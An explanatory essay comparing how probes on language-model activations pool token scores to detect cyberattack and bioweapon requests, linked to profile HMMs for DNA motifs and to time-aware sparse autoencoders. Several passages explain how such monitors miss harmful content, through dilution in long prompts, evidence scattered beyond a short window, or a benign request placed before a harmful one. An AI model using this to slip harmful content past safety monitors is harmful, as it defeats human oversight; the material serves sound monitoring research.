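Suppose each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores +5 and all other tokens score −1. The table compares this passage with a single token that scores +5 by accident.

| Rule | Stray token in 100 | Passage in 100 | Passage in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | +0.20 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | −0.4 | +5 | +5 |

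With a cutoff of zero, the mean detects the passage only in prompts shorter than 120 tokens. In a 900,000-token prompt, 150,000 tokens would have to score +5 to raise the mean to zero.

A lower cutoff doesn't help much. In a 10,000-token prompt, the passage raises the mean score by 0.012. If the scores of ordinary tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of a harmless prompt would have a standard deviation of 0.01. Real prompts also differ in subject and style, which shifts their means much more.

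Taking the maximum score never dilutes a passage, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the cutoff, a prompt of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90 false hits on average. As with chance matches in a genome, false hits may cluster without changing this average. To keep the risk for the long prompt at 1%, the rate per token would have to fall to about one in 90 million.

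Averaging over a short window makes such a low rate easier to reach. Suppose that harmless tokens' scores are Gaussian and independent, with a standard deviation of 1. To allow one false alarm per 90 million positions, the single-token cutoff must be 5.6 above the average harmless score. The mean of ten tokens varies less, so its cutoff needs to be only 1.8 above that average. A ten-token passage that raises every score by 3 would almost always pass the ten-token cutoff, but its highest-scoring token would pass the single-token cutoff only about 5% of the time. The real advantage is smaller, because averaging removes less noise when neighbouring tokens' errors are correlated.

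The width of the window has to fit the length of the passage. For the 20-token passage scoring +5 per token, the highest average is 2 with a 40-token window and only −0.4 with a 200-token window.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons and found that the pooling rule made a large difference. Their mean and EMA probes had the same training and differed only in how they pooled scores at test time. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, a language model that needs about 0.6% of the monitored model's computation. The EMA probe did better than a classifier that needs about 2%.

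### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling on much longer inputs. Their probes use activations from a middle layer of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, but no long prompts.

The long test prompts are short requests with whole code repositories added until the total length is close to the model's limit. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request comes before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

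They set each probe's cutoff on short prompts held out from training, choosing the cutoff that minimised 5 times the miss rate plus 50 times the false positive rate on ordinary prompts. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the same short prompts.

Besides linear probes, they tested attention probes, which learn how much each token should count. If yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small network has processed it, the pooled score is

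(a₁·v₁ + … + aₙ·vₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) and vⱼ = v·yⱼ

Here v and q are learned vectors: v scores each token, and q sets each token's weight. A probe can have several pairs of these vectors, called heads, and adds up their results. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes this weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The maximum-based probes in the table instead keep the highest vⱼ for each head.

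| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in a rolling window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, default number of heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
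| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Results on short prompts did not predict these differences. The attention probe's miss rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the selected probe's on short attacks, but 85 points higher on long ones.

Attention can limit dilution, but not enough in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Suppose that q·y is 8 higher for the tokens of a harmful passage than for the rest, so each gets about 3,000 times the weight. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a 20-token passage gets 98% of the total weight. In 900,000 tokens, it gets 6%. If the passage's tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, the pooled score falls from 4.9 to −0.6.

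The maximum-based probes show the false alarm problem. The one with 20 heads flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82.1% of long ones. It may have done much worse than the probe with fewer heads because it adds up 20 maxima, each of which tends to rise with the length of the prompt. Chance may also have contributed, since Kramár and colleagues report that results for this kind of pooling vary widely between random starting points. When they trained a probe with attention and switched to the maximum for testing, it missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

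Every cutoff came from short prompts, so some of these failures could be due to the cutoff rather than how the probes ranked the prompts. Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, but changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. With the original weights, which favour higher cutoffs, the 20-head probe flagged 23.4% of long harmless prompts and missed 0.9% of long attacks, so its cutoff was a large part of the problem.

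However, the cutoff alone does not explain the rolling window's advantage. With the original weights, the EMA probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 4.2% of long harmless prompts, while the maximum with the default number of heads missed 3.9% and flagged 3.3%. The selected probe has lower rates of both errors, at 3.0% and 1.2% in the table, but its miss rate depends heavily on the weights. With the original weights, it missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts.

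Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to write software to move them in and out during training. The rolling window gets nearly the same result from short examples. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the long harmless prompts when asked to classify them itself.

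### What a short window still misses

The long prompts suit a short window. Each contains a single unbroken request surrounded by largely unrelated code, so a ten-token window can fall entirely inside the request. Ten activations can also contain information about a request much longer than ten tokens, because attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens.

Scattered evidence is harder to detect with a fixed window. If the 20 tokens at +5 were spread out with 50 tokens between them, no window of ten would contain more than one, and the highest rolling mean would be −0.4, even though the total evidence would be the same as in the unbroken passage.

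A weak signal that runs through a whole text is also easier to detect by averaging over more tokens. Suppose the tokens of a 1,000-token text score, on average, half a standard deviation above normal. If the tokens vary independently, the mean of the whole text is about 16 standard deviations above its normal value, but the mean of a typical ten-token window is only about 1.6 above.

McKenzie and colleagues found a case of this kind when they trained probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They tested the probes on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Attention, the mean, and a softmax rule that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens all did well. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did worse overall, though they did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues think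 that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, while in the medical dialogues specific words may be enough.

Their attention probe made both kinds of error even at these lengths. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a travel itinerary.

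The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 26.3% of attacks that developed only over several turns of conversation, compared with 3.0% of those in the long prompts. The narrow window is probably not the only cause, since attention over the whole prompt missed 35.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%, and the training set contained only 41 such attacks. The EMA probe missed only 5.4% but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Pooling cannot restore information that the token scores lack, and tracking how a message's meaning changes during a conversation is a separate problem from window width.

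## Models that let the length vary

A weight matrix scores a site with an extra letter poorly because it cannot skip that letter. A hidden Markov model (HMM), a probabilistic model that moves through a series of unseen states, can skip it. Most of the states emit one symbol, and the model can take different routes through them, so its matches can differ in length. Interpretability researchers have a related problem with SAEs, which normally encode each token alone. Since 2025, they have proposed several ways for a feature to cover a longer stretch of text.

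### Match, insert and delete states

An HMM has two main sets of probabilities, as Yoon explains in *Hidden Markov Models and their Applications in Biological Sequence Analysis* (2009). The transition probability t(i, j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and the emission probability e(x | i) is the chance of emitting symbol x in state i. Each move depends only on the current state. We observe the symbols and have to infer the states from them.

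A profile HMM arranges its states to represent a set of aligned sequences. *Cache-Oblivious parallel SIMD Viterbi decoding for sequence search in HMMER* credits Krogh and colleagues with developing it in 1994. Each column of the motif has three states:

- a match state, which emits a letter with the probabilities of that column;
- an insert state, which emits extra letters between that column and the next;
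- a delete state, which emits nothing and so skips the column.

The model moves through the columns only from left to right. In a profile HMM for the ten invented sites, TAGC passes through the four match states. TACGC passes through the first two match states, uses the insert state for the extra C, and finishes in the last two match states. TAC, which lacks the G, passes through the third delete state.

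If insertions and deletions have probability zero, the model always moves from one match state to the next, so there is only one path. The probability of a word is then the product of its letter probabilities in the four columns. Dividing by the word's background probability and taking the logarithm gives the weight matrix score. A weight matrix is therefore a profile HMM without gaps. Yoon builds the full model by starting with the match states and then adding the insert and delete states.

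Now suppose that the model can open an insertion between any two columns with probability 0.05 and closes it after each inserted letter with probability 0.5. Deletions stay forbidden. In the profile HMM that *Predicting conserved protein motifs with Sub-HMMs* describes, insert states emit letters at their background frequencies. With that rule, the inserted C in TACGC is equally probable under the site model and the background, so it adds 0 bits. The other four letters add 5.77 bits, as they do in TAGC. Opening the insertion adds log₂ 0.05 = −4.32 bits, and closing it adds log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. Passing the other two junctions without an insertion adds log₂ 0.95 = −0.07 bits each. The total is

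5.77 − 4.32 − 1 − 0.07 − 0.07 ≈ 0.3 bits

The best window of the plain matrix scores −2.48 bits, and the intact site scores 5.77.

The penalty for an inserted letter hardly grows with the length of the motif, so long motifs benefit more from a model that allows insertions. If we write the four-letter matrix out three times in a row, the best twelve-letter site scores 17.3 bits. With one extra letter in the middle, that site still scores about 11.2 bits in the HMM, whereas a plain matrix would misalign half of its columns.

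### Finding the best path or adding up all paths

TACGC has two other possible alignments with a single insertion.

| Inserted letter | Letters in match states | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A, after column 1 | T, C, G, C | −5.06 |
| C, after column 2 | T, A, G, C | 0.30 |
| G, after column 3 | T, A, C, C | −4.35 |

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path, which here scores 0.30 bits. The forward algorithm adds up the probabilities of all paths, which gives 0.39 bits. Both work through the sequence one letter at a time. Let V(n, i) be the probability of the best path that emits the first n letters and ends in state i, and let F(n, i) be the total probability of all such paths. Then

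V(n, i) = e(xₙ | i) × the largest V(n − 1, k) × t(k, i) over all states k

F(n, i) = e(xₙ | i) × the sum of F(n − 1, k) × t(k, i) over all states k

A delete state emits nothing, so a program moves to the next state without moving to the next letter. With M states and L letters there can be M^L paths, but the algorithms need only about L × M² steps. For the example's seven states and five letters, that is 245 steps instead of up to 16,807 paths. The recursion that found the best-scoring run of DNA tokens in a text also keeps only the best result so far.

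The forward score is more useful when several alignments are plausible, because each one is evidence for the motif. *An FPGA-based hardware accelerator supporting sensitive sequence homology filtering* attributes the high sensitivity of profile HMMs partly to the forward algorithm and partly to their position-specific probabilities.

A similar sum also works with an ordinary matrix. Van Nimwegen describes a model that, at each step, emits either one background letter, with probability 1 − π, or a whole site of l letters, with probability π. If Fₙ is the total probability of all arrangements of sites in the first n letters, then

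Fₙ = Fₙ₋₁ × (1 − π) × q(sₙ) + Fₙ₋ₗ × π × P(last l letters | site)

This model includes the base rate, π, and allows any number of sites in a sequence. But every site still has exactly l letters.

### The cost in parameters and data

A column of a DNA matrix has three free probabilities, since the four must add up to 1. A profile HMM also needs transition probabilities. *Improved profile HMM performance by assessment of critical algorithmic features* counts nine transitions per column in the program SAM and seven in HMMER, which forbids moves between insert and delete states. The transition probabilities out of each of the three states must add up to 1, so four of HMMER's seven are free. A DNA column then has seven free values instead of three, even if insert states use the background letter probabilities. A protein column already has 19 free letter probabilities, so the four extra values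 add only about a fifth.

Insertions are also rare, which makes their probabilities hard to estimate. If 5% of a protein's sites have an extra letter at a given junction, a sample of ten sites has a 60% chance of containing none. Yoon describes the usual method, which counts transitions in the alignment and adds pseudocounts. In a small sample, the pseudocounts largely determine the penalty for a gap.

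Reid and colleagues allowed only one optional letter, near the centre of the motif, because training becomes harder as the number of possible models grows. Even then, they had to fix the frequency of sites almost completely in advance. Otherwise, training favoured a vague motif with many matches over a precise one with fewer.

They tested the method on six collections of sequences that proteins had bound in experiments. It found the optional letter in 3% of p53 sites, 5% of Stat5 sites and 32% of Sp1 sites. On held-out sequences, it was no more accurate on average than existing methods, including MEME, a widely used program for fixed-length motifs. For p53 this is expected, because recovering 3% of sites can't improve sensitivity by much. Sensitivity could improve more for Sp1, but the results were mixed. The new motif separated bound sequences from shuffled ones better than the known matrix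 did, but worse when the negatives were random stretches of the genome.

*Discovering Sequence Motifs with Arbitrary Insertions and Deletions* (Frith, Saunders and colleagues, 2008) presents GLAM2, a program that allows gaps anywhere in a motif. It recovered known protein motifs of variable width more accurately than two alternatives. In Reid and colleagues' comparison, GLAM2 gave the best motif for the protein NRSF, which binds a 21-letter site, but a long and vague one for p53.

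An insert state that repeats with a fixed probability also makes a shorter gap more likely than a longer one. In *E. coli* promoters, however, the most common gap length is 17 letters. An insert state with that average length would produce a gap of exactly 17 letters only 2% of the time, far less often than real promoters do. A better model would have 17 match states with background letter probabilities, plus rare insertions and deletions.

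Some models called "gapped" have a fixed length, so an inserted letter would still shift the rest of the site out of alignment with the matrix. The gapped matrices in *Identification of Predictive Cis-Regulatory Elements Using a Discriminative Objective Function* leave out uninformative columns, which suits the yeast protein Gal4, whose site has two conserved groups of letters a fixed distance apart. In *MARZ*, Zellers, Drewell and Dresch (2015) tested 32 patterns of considered and ignored letters on the fruit fly protein Hunchback. Many beat standard models, but the results depended on how strong the binding sites were.

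### A new cutoff

A cutoff chosen for the matrix can't be reused for the HMM, because intact sites lose 0.22 bits for having no insertion. TAAC and TAAT fall from 5.21 to 4.99, so a cutoff of 5 passes two words instead of four.

However, random DNA also has more ways to match, since each starting position has several possible alignments. With a cutoff just low enough to accept TACGC, the best path passes at about 9% of positions in random DNA. Without the insertion path, 7.8% would pass, so the extra alignments add few matches here. The plain matrix would flag about 20% of positions at the cutoff it needs to accept TACGC.

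The column-by-column calculation of exact p-values no longer applies directly, because a word's score is the best of several totals or a sum over several paths. *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation* treats the search as a test between two complete models, one for related sequences and one for random ones. Each model assigns probabilities to sequences of every length, so the score is still a likelihood ratio.

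### Do SAE features outlast their tokens?

A profile HMM for activations would need examples of a concept with their parts aligned, which ordinary text rarely provides. Researchers have instead tried to make SAE features last for more than one token.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions behind the usual way of training an SAE, in which the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are independent of those active at any other, much as a weight matrix assumes that positions are independent. This training also assumes that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout a text.

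Language model activations fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of up to 500 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. They include a baseline because even 500 random vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector. They also found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that the number of features needed grows.

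Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the same structure in individual features. They trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, found the tokens where each feature was active, and measured how far later activations still lay along that feature's direction. They compared ordinary documents with a control made by joining sentences from different documents.

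The signal faded much more slowly in ordinary documents than in the control. It fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in ordinary documents and τ^−0.9 in the control, where τ is the number of tokens since the feature was active. By these formulas, the signal after 100 tokens is 23% of its value after one token in ordinary documents, but less than 2% in the control.

This measure cannot distinguish a signal that persists from one that stops and later returns. In an article about cars, a feature for cars will often become active again a few sentences later, and the measure counts those new activations as persistence.

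Luo and colleagues also tested whether feature activity from earlier tokens could recover what the SAE had missed. They gave each feature one learned weight and added the weighted activity to the reconstruction of the current activation. In Pythia-160M, this removed 0.89% of a standard SAE's remaining error when the activity came from the previous token, and 0.22% when it came from 32 tokens earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction fell from about 0.40% at one token to 0.02% at 16. Activity from unrelated documents did not reduce the error. Past features therefore contain a little of the information that the SAE misses.

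### A memory for each feature

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE gives every feature a state that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = k × h(t − 1) + (1 − k) × a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activity at token t, computed from that token's activation as in a standard SAE, and h(t) is the feature's state. The SAE reconstructs the activation from the states instead of the activities. Training sets a separate k for each feature, between 0 and 0.999, and raises it if carrying the feature forward improves later reconstructions. The moving average used to pool probe scores has the same formula, but the probe's designers set its single rate by hand.

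Without new activity, a state falls to a fraction kⁿ of its value after n tokens. It halves in about 7 tokens if k = 0.9 and in 693 tokens if k = 0.999, the upper limit. In Pythia-160M, however, the median k was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was 0.44, so at least 95% of features lose more than half of their state within one token. Larger models had slower features, but even in Pythia-12B the 95th percentile was 0.62, which gives a half-life of about one and a half tokens. The slowest feature among the paper's examples, one for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B, has k = 0.918 and a half-life of about 8 tokens.

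The memory did not harm reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B, where the Persistent SAE and a standard BatchTopK SAE both explained 73% of the variance. However, the Persistent SAE reconstructed each token from more values, with about 560 features in a nonzero state compared with about 20 active features in the standard SAE. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest values in each, the Persistent SAE explained 69% and the standard one 72%.

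To test what the slow features represent, they joined passages from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, so that the subject changed partway through the text. They trained linear probes on different portions of the Gemma-2-2B features to predict the subject at each token.

| Features | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, random choice | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
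| Standard SAE averaged with k = 0.9, random choice | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random choice | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features, 164 in all, predicted the subject almost as well as the whole dictionary. Luo and colleagues found them by sorting on k, without using subject labels. However, a probe with access to all features did best on a standard SAE with its activity averaged over time. Someone who only wants to predict the subject can therefore use this simpler method. The Persistent SAE is better if the same features must also reconstruct the activations, or if the probe can use only a few of them.

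The slow features also helped to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at first, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. Decay alone probably cannot explain why the signal lasted, because a state with a half-life of 8 tokens would have halved more than 40 times after 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the slow features also become active again, because the model's activations still contain information about the injection. Unless some of the slow features have a k very close to the limit, these new activations must supply most of the signal.

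### Where the likeness to an HMM ends

A persistent feature resembles an HMM state that repeats itself. In the worked example, the insert state repeats with probability 0.5, so the chance that an insertion continues for n more letters is 0.5ⁿ. A feature with k = 0.5 decays at the same rate. In both cases, one number sets a typical duration without fixing the length.

But an HMM can leave a state as soon as the evidence changes, whereas a persistent feature fades at a fixed rate. Suppose an HMM has one state for each of two topics and stays in the same state with probability 0.999. The text then switches topic, and each new token is ten times as probable under the new topic as under the old one. After three tokens the two topics are about equally probable, and after four the new one is favoured by 11 to 1. A feature with k = 0.999 and no new activity would keep 99.6% of its state after four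 tokens. The features for the new topic can become active at once, but they do not switch off the old ones.

State order also matters in a profile HMM, because each match state leads to the next column of the motif. In a Persistent SAE, each state depends only on that feature's own past, so the SAE cannot require one feature to follow another. It can record that parts of a pattern occurred recently, but it does not align them. Luo and colleagues found groups of features that tend to be active near each other and follow the same subject, although the update does not link them.

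However, a Persistent SAE can carry much more information forward than an HMM can. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) proves that the information an HMM passes from earlier to later symbols cannot exceed the logarithm of its number of states. For an HMM with 16,384 states, as many as the Persistent SAE has features, the limit is 14 bits, while the SAE can carry forward several hundred numbers at once. Yoon describes a related weakness of HMMs. When an RNA molecule folds, letters far apart in its sequence pair up, and an ordinary HMM cannot represent these pairs well. Yoon and others have therefore used an extended HMM that stores earlier letters in memory.

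Finally, the states of a Persistent SAE are not probabilities and, like the activities of a standard SAE, they are not log-odds scores either.

### Training neighbouring tokens to agree

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instead of adding a memory. It reserves 20% of the features for high-level properties, such as the subject of a text, and leaves the rest for details such as grammar. The high-level features are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other features help reconstruct what is left.

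An extra term in the loss, called a contrastive loss, makes the high-level features similar at neighbouring tokens. If z is the vector of high-level features at one token and z₁, …, z_N are the corresponding vectors at the preceding tokens of N different texts, with z₁ from the same text as z, the loss is

−log [exp(cos(z, z₁)) / (exp(cos(z, z₁)) + … + exp(cos(z, z_N)))]

A corresponding term works in the other direction, from the preceding token to the current one. With four texts, the loss is 0.74 if z has a cosine similarity of 1 with its own neighbour and 0 with the other three. If the features never changed, all four similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 1.39. The loss is therefore lower when features are stable within a text but differ between texts.

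These Temporal SAEs explained 94% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 75% in Gemma-2-2B, within about a percentage point of standard SAEs. Probes on their features were better than probes on standard SAE features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on change, the score for subjects fell by 0.07 and the score for questions by 0.10. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of its neighbour, raised the score for questions by 0.11 but lowered the score for parts of speech by 0.10.

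Once trained, a Temporal SAE still encodes each token separately, so any information about earlier tokens must already be in the current activation. Some of the SAE's features stayed active after a text had moved on to an unrelated subject, which Bhalla and colleagues interpret as a sign that the language model itself retains past context.

Luo and colleagues object that the researcher has to decide in advance how many features should be slow. They also found that the two groups did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply features change between tokens, with lower values meaning smoother features. In Pythia-160M, they reported 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for the others, but Luo and colleagues found the reverse with their own version of the Temporal SAE, at 0.18 and 0.11. On Gemma-2-2B, both teams found the high-level features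 smoother. The separation between the groups may therefore depend on details of training.

Luo and colleagues point out that the same measure favours Persistent SAEs by design, because the update multiplies every new activation by 1 − k. Before averaging, the slow features' activity was less smooth than that of a standard SAE.

### Separating the predictable part

Temporal Feature Analysis, a method by Lubana and colleagues, splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is novel. An attention layer computes the predictable part, and a sparse set of features represents the novel part. The method assumes independence over time only for the novel part.

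Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part tracked the events of a story and correctly represented garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a wrong reading. Standard SAEs did much worse on both tasks. The predictable part can use any earlier token, whereas a Persistent SAE can only let old activity fade.

This flexibility requires a much larger model. Luo and colleagues trained each method on about 500 million tokens, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. The table shows the share of variance each method explained.

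| Method | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B, 20 largest values only | Parameters for Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE (BatchTopK) | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 76 million |
| Temporal SAE | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.1 billion |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 76 million |

Temporal Feature Analysis did worst, especially when its decoder could use only 20 values, because its predictable part spreads information over thousands of features. The comparison is somewhat unfair. The model has over a billion parameters and may need more than 500 million tokens of training. Its designers intended only the novel part to be sparse, and they built it for tasks that reconstruction does not measure.

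### One set of features for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use a window that covers one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, so its length varies with the message. They average a language model's activations over each turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. A turn then has about 128 active features, however long it is.

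Averaging before encoding gives a different result from averaging the features afterwards, because the encoder has a cutoff. Suppose a feature's score is 5 above its cutoff at one token in a turn and 1 below it at the other 99 tokens. In a standard SAE, the feature has an activity of 5 at that one token. With averaging first, the score is 0.94 below the cutoff, so the feature is inactive for the whole turn. Averaging first therefore removes details of single words and keeps properties that many tokens share, such as topic and style.

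Der and colleagues trained the SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 1.6 million turns from real chatbot conversations. They then gave Claude descriptions of the active features and ran several tests. In one, Claude had to pick the right turn out of ten. In another, it chose which of two feature lists described a turn more completely. For the standard SAE, they ranked features by either their highest or their total activity in the turn.

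| Features | Right turn out of ten | Comparisons of completeness won |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, highest activity | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Standard SAE, total activity | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged SAE | 73.9% | 87.9% |

The best method depends on the purpose, since a rare word helps identify a particular text but is a poor guide to its overall character. In one example, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers, whereas the standard SAE's top features covered only digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so the tests on 2,000 turns are stronger evidence.

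They also criticise the assumption behind Temporal SAEs that features for concepts change smoothly from one token to the next. In their experience, these features are often active at scattered tokens. An average over the turn does not depend on where those tokens are. A Persistent SAE can bridge the gaps between those tokens only if the gaps are short compared with the feature's half-life. With k = 0.918, for example, 18% of the state is left after 20 tokens.

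Turn averages give every token the same weight, although Der and colleagues cite evidence that language models concentrate information at certain tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Averaging also loses the details of individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE to reconstruct single-token activations, its squared error was 1.8 times the average squared length of the activations, so an output of all zeros would have been more accurate. A combined SAE, with half of its features trained on averages, reconstructed these activations almost as well as a standard SAE, but it described turns less completely than the turn-averaged SAE did.

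A turn's boundaries also do not always match a concept's. Averaging over a long turn can hide a short harmful passage, as averaging a probe's scores does. Der and colleagues applied their SAE to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of a typical training example, and in the cases they show, it still identified the main topics. These topics run through the whole document, so the examples do not test whether the SAE can find a short passage.

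## When a match depends on context

Allowing insertions keeps a site's letters in the right columns, but the score still adds a separate contribution for each position, so it is wrong if the effect of one letter depends on another letter in the site. Even a perfect model of the sites can mispredict binding, because binding also depends on what surrounds a site. In a language model, context changes the activation itself.

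### Letters that depend on each other

Suppose a protein binds only AT and TA, and both are equally common among its sites. At each position, half the letters are A and half are T, so against a uniform background each letter scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. AT and TA therefore each score 2 bits, but so do AA and TT, which the protein never binds. The true log-odds score of AT and TA is 3 bits, because each has probability 1/2 among sites and 1/16 in the background.

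No other weights would separate the two groups. Whatever numbers the matrix contains,

score(AT) + score(TA) = score(AA) + score(TT)

because both sides add up the same four entries. If AT and TA both scored above a cutoff and AA and TT both scored below it, the left side would be larger than the right. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR, and no linear detector can represent it.

A pairwise model adds a term for every pair of positions:

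S(s) = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ wᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

In the example, a pair term of +1 for AT and TA and a large negative term for AA and TT give the right scores.

Pair terms also correct an error in the matrix built from the earlier set of ten sites, which contains TAGC five times, TAAT four times and AAGT once. The matrix gives TAAC 5.21 bits, although no site ends in AC. With a total pseudocount of 1, AC has a probability of 0.006 at the last two positions, compared with 0.184 if they were independent. The pair term is log₂(0.006/0.184), or about −5.0 bits, which lowers TAAC to 0.2 bits. TAAT rises to 6.2 bits because AT is twice as probable as it would be if the two positions were independent.

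But ten sites are weak evidence for such a term. If the two positions were independent, 2.4% of samples with these letter counts would have no A paired with C. A ten-letter motif has 45 pairs of positions, so if every position varied this much, about one pair would show the same pattern by chance. A matrix for ten letters has 30 free values. Terms for neighbouring positions would add 81, while terms for all pairs would add 405.

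### How much pair terms gain

*A General Pairwise Interaction Model Provides an Accurate Description* fitted a model with terms for pairs of positions to ChIP-seq data from flies and mice. A weight matrix usually failed to reproduce the statistics of the observed sites. However, a model that describes known sites better may not find many more new ones.

In *Automated incorporation of pairwise dependency in transcription factor binding site prediction*, Omidi, Zavolan and colleagues (2017) describe a dilemma in choosing which pairs of positions to model. Models that only allow dependencies between neighbouring positions are easy to use but miss the dependencies between distant positions that appear in the data. Models that allow dependencies between any positions tend to overfit, and the usual remedies are hard for non-experts to apply. Their method includes pair terms automatically.

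The benefit of modeling dependencies also depends on the cutoff. *Motif models proposing independent and interdependent impacts of nucleotides* compared weight matrices with two models that allow dependencies, BaMM and SiteGA, on the plant *Arabidopsis*. These two models were competitive with the matrix mainly at looser cutoffs, with false positive rates between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 1,000. At a strict cutoff, even the sites that BaMM found showed no dependencies. A matrix may therefore be enough for the strongest sites, while pair terms help find weaker ones.

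In *Position Weight Matrix or Acyclic Probabilistic Finite Automaton*, Lavezzo, Lauretto and colleagues (2024) derived a rule that uses the dependencies between positions in each set of sites to choose between a matrix and a more complex model for that set.

A fair comparison with pairwise models also needs a well-fitted matrix. In Ruan and Stormo's simulations, saturated binding made positions look dependent even though their energies were additive. A pairwise model built from those counts would include interactions that the protein does not have. Ruan and Stormo also cite a test in which the best programs overall added energies position by position and allowed for saturation. Pair terms are still worth adding for some proteins, but part of their apparent advantage may come from comparison with matrices built by counting.

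For proteins that do need pair terms, Ruan and Stormo suggest measuring those terms directly. If only neighbouring positions interact, an eight-letter motif requires measuring 87 variants of the best word, out of 65,536 possible words.

### The same word in different places

A weight matrix estimates P(sequence | bound), the probability that a bound site has a given sequence. Ruan and Stormo point out that biologists usually want P(bound | sequence), the probability that the protein occupies a given sequence. The values of P(sequence | bound) must add up to 1 over all sequences, but those of P(bound | sequence) can be close to 1 for many sequences at once or close to 0 for every sequence, depending on how much of the protein the cell contains.

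In one simulation, a plentiful protein still occupied a mutated word 79% of the time. If the protein were so scarce that it occupied its best word only 5% of the time, it would occupy the mutated word 0.9% of the time. The word and its binding energy would be the same in both cases, so a score computed from the sequence alone cannot predict both occupancies.

Binding depends on location as well as concentration. In cells with a nucleus, DNA is packed with proteins into chromatin, and many transcription factors cannot reach sites where the packing is tight. Boeva describes pioneer factors, which can bind packed DNA and recruit enzymes that open it so that other factors can bind. The same word can therefore be a working site in one type of cell and unused in another. Letters on either side of a site and competition from other proteins also affect binding.

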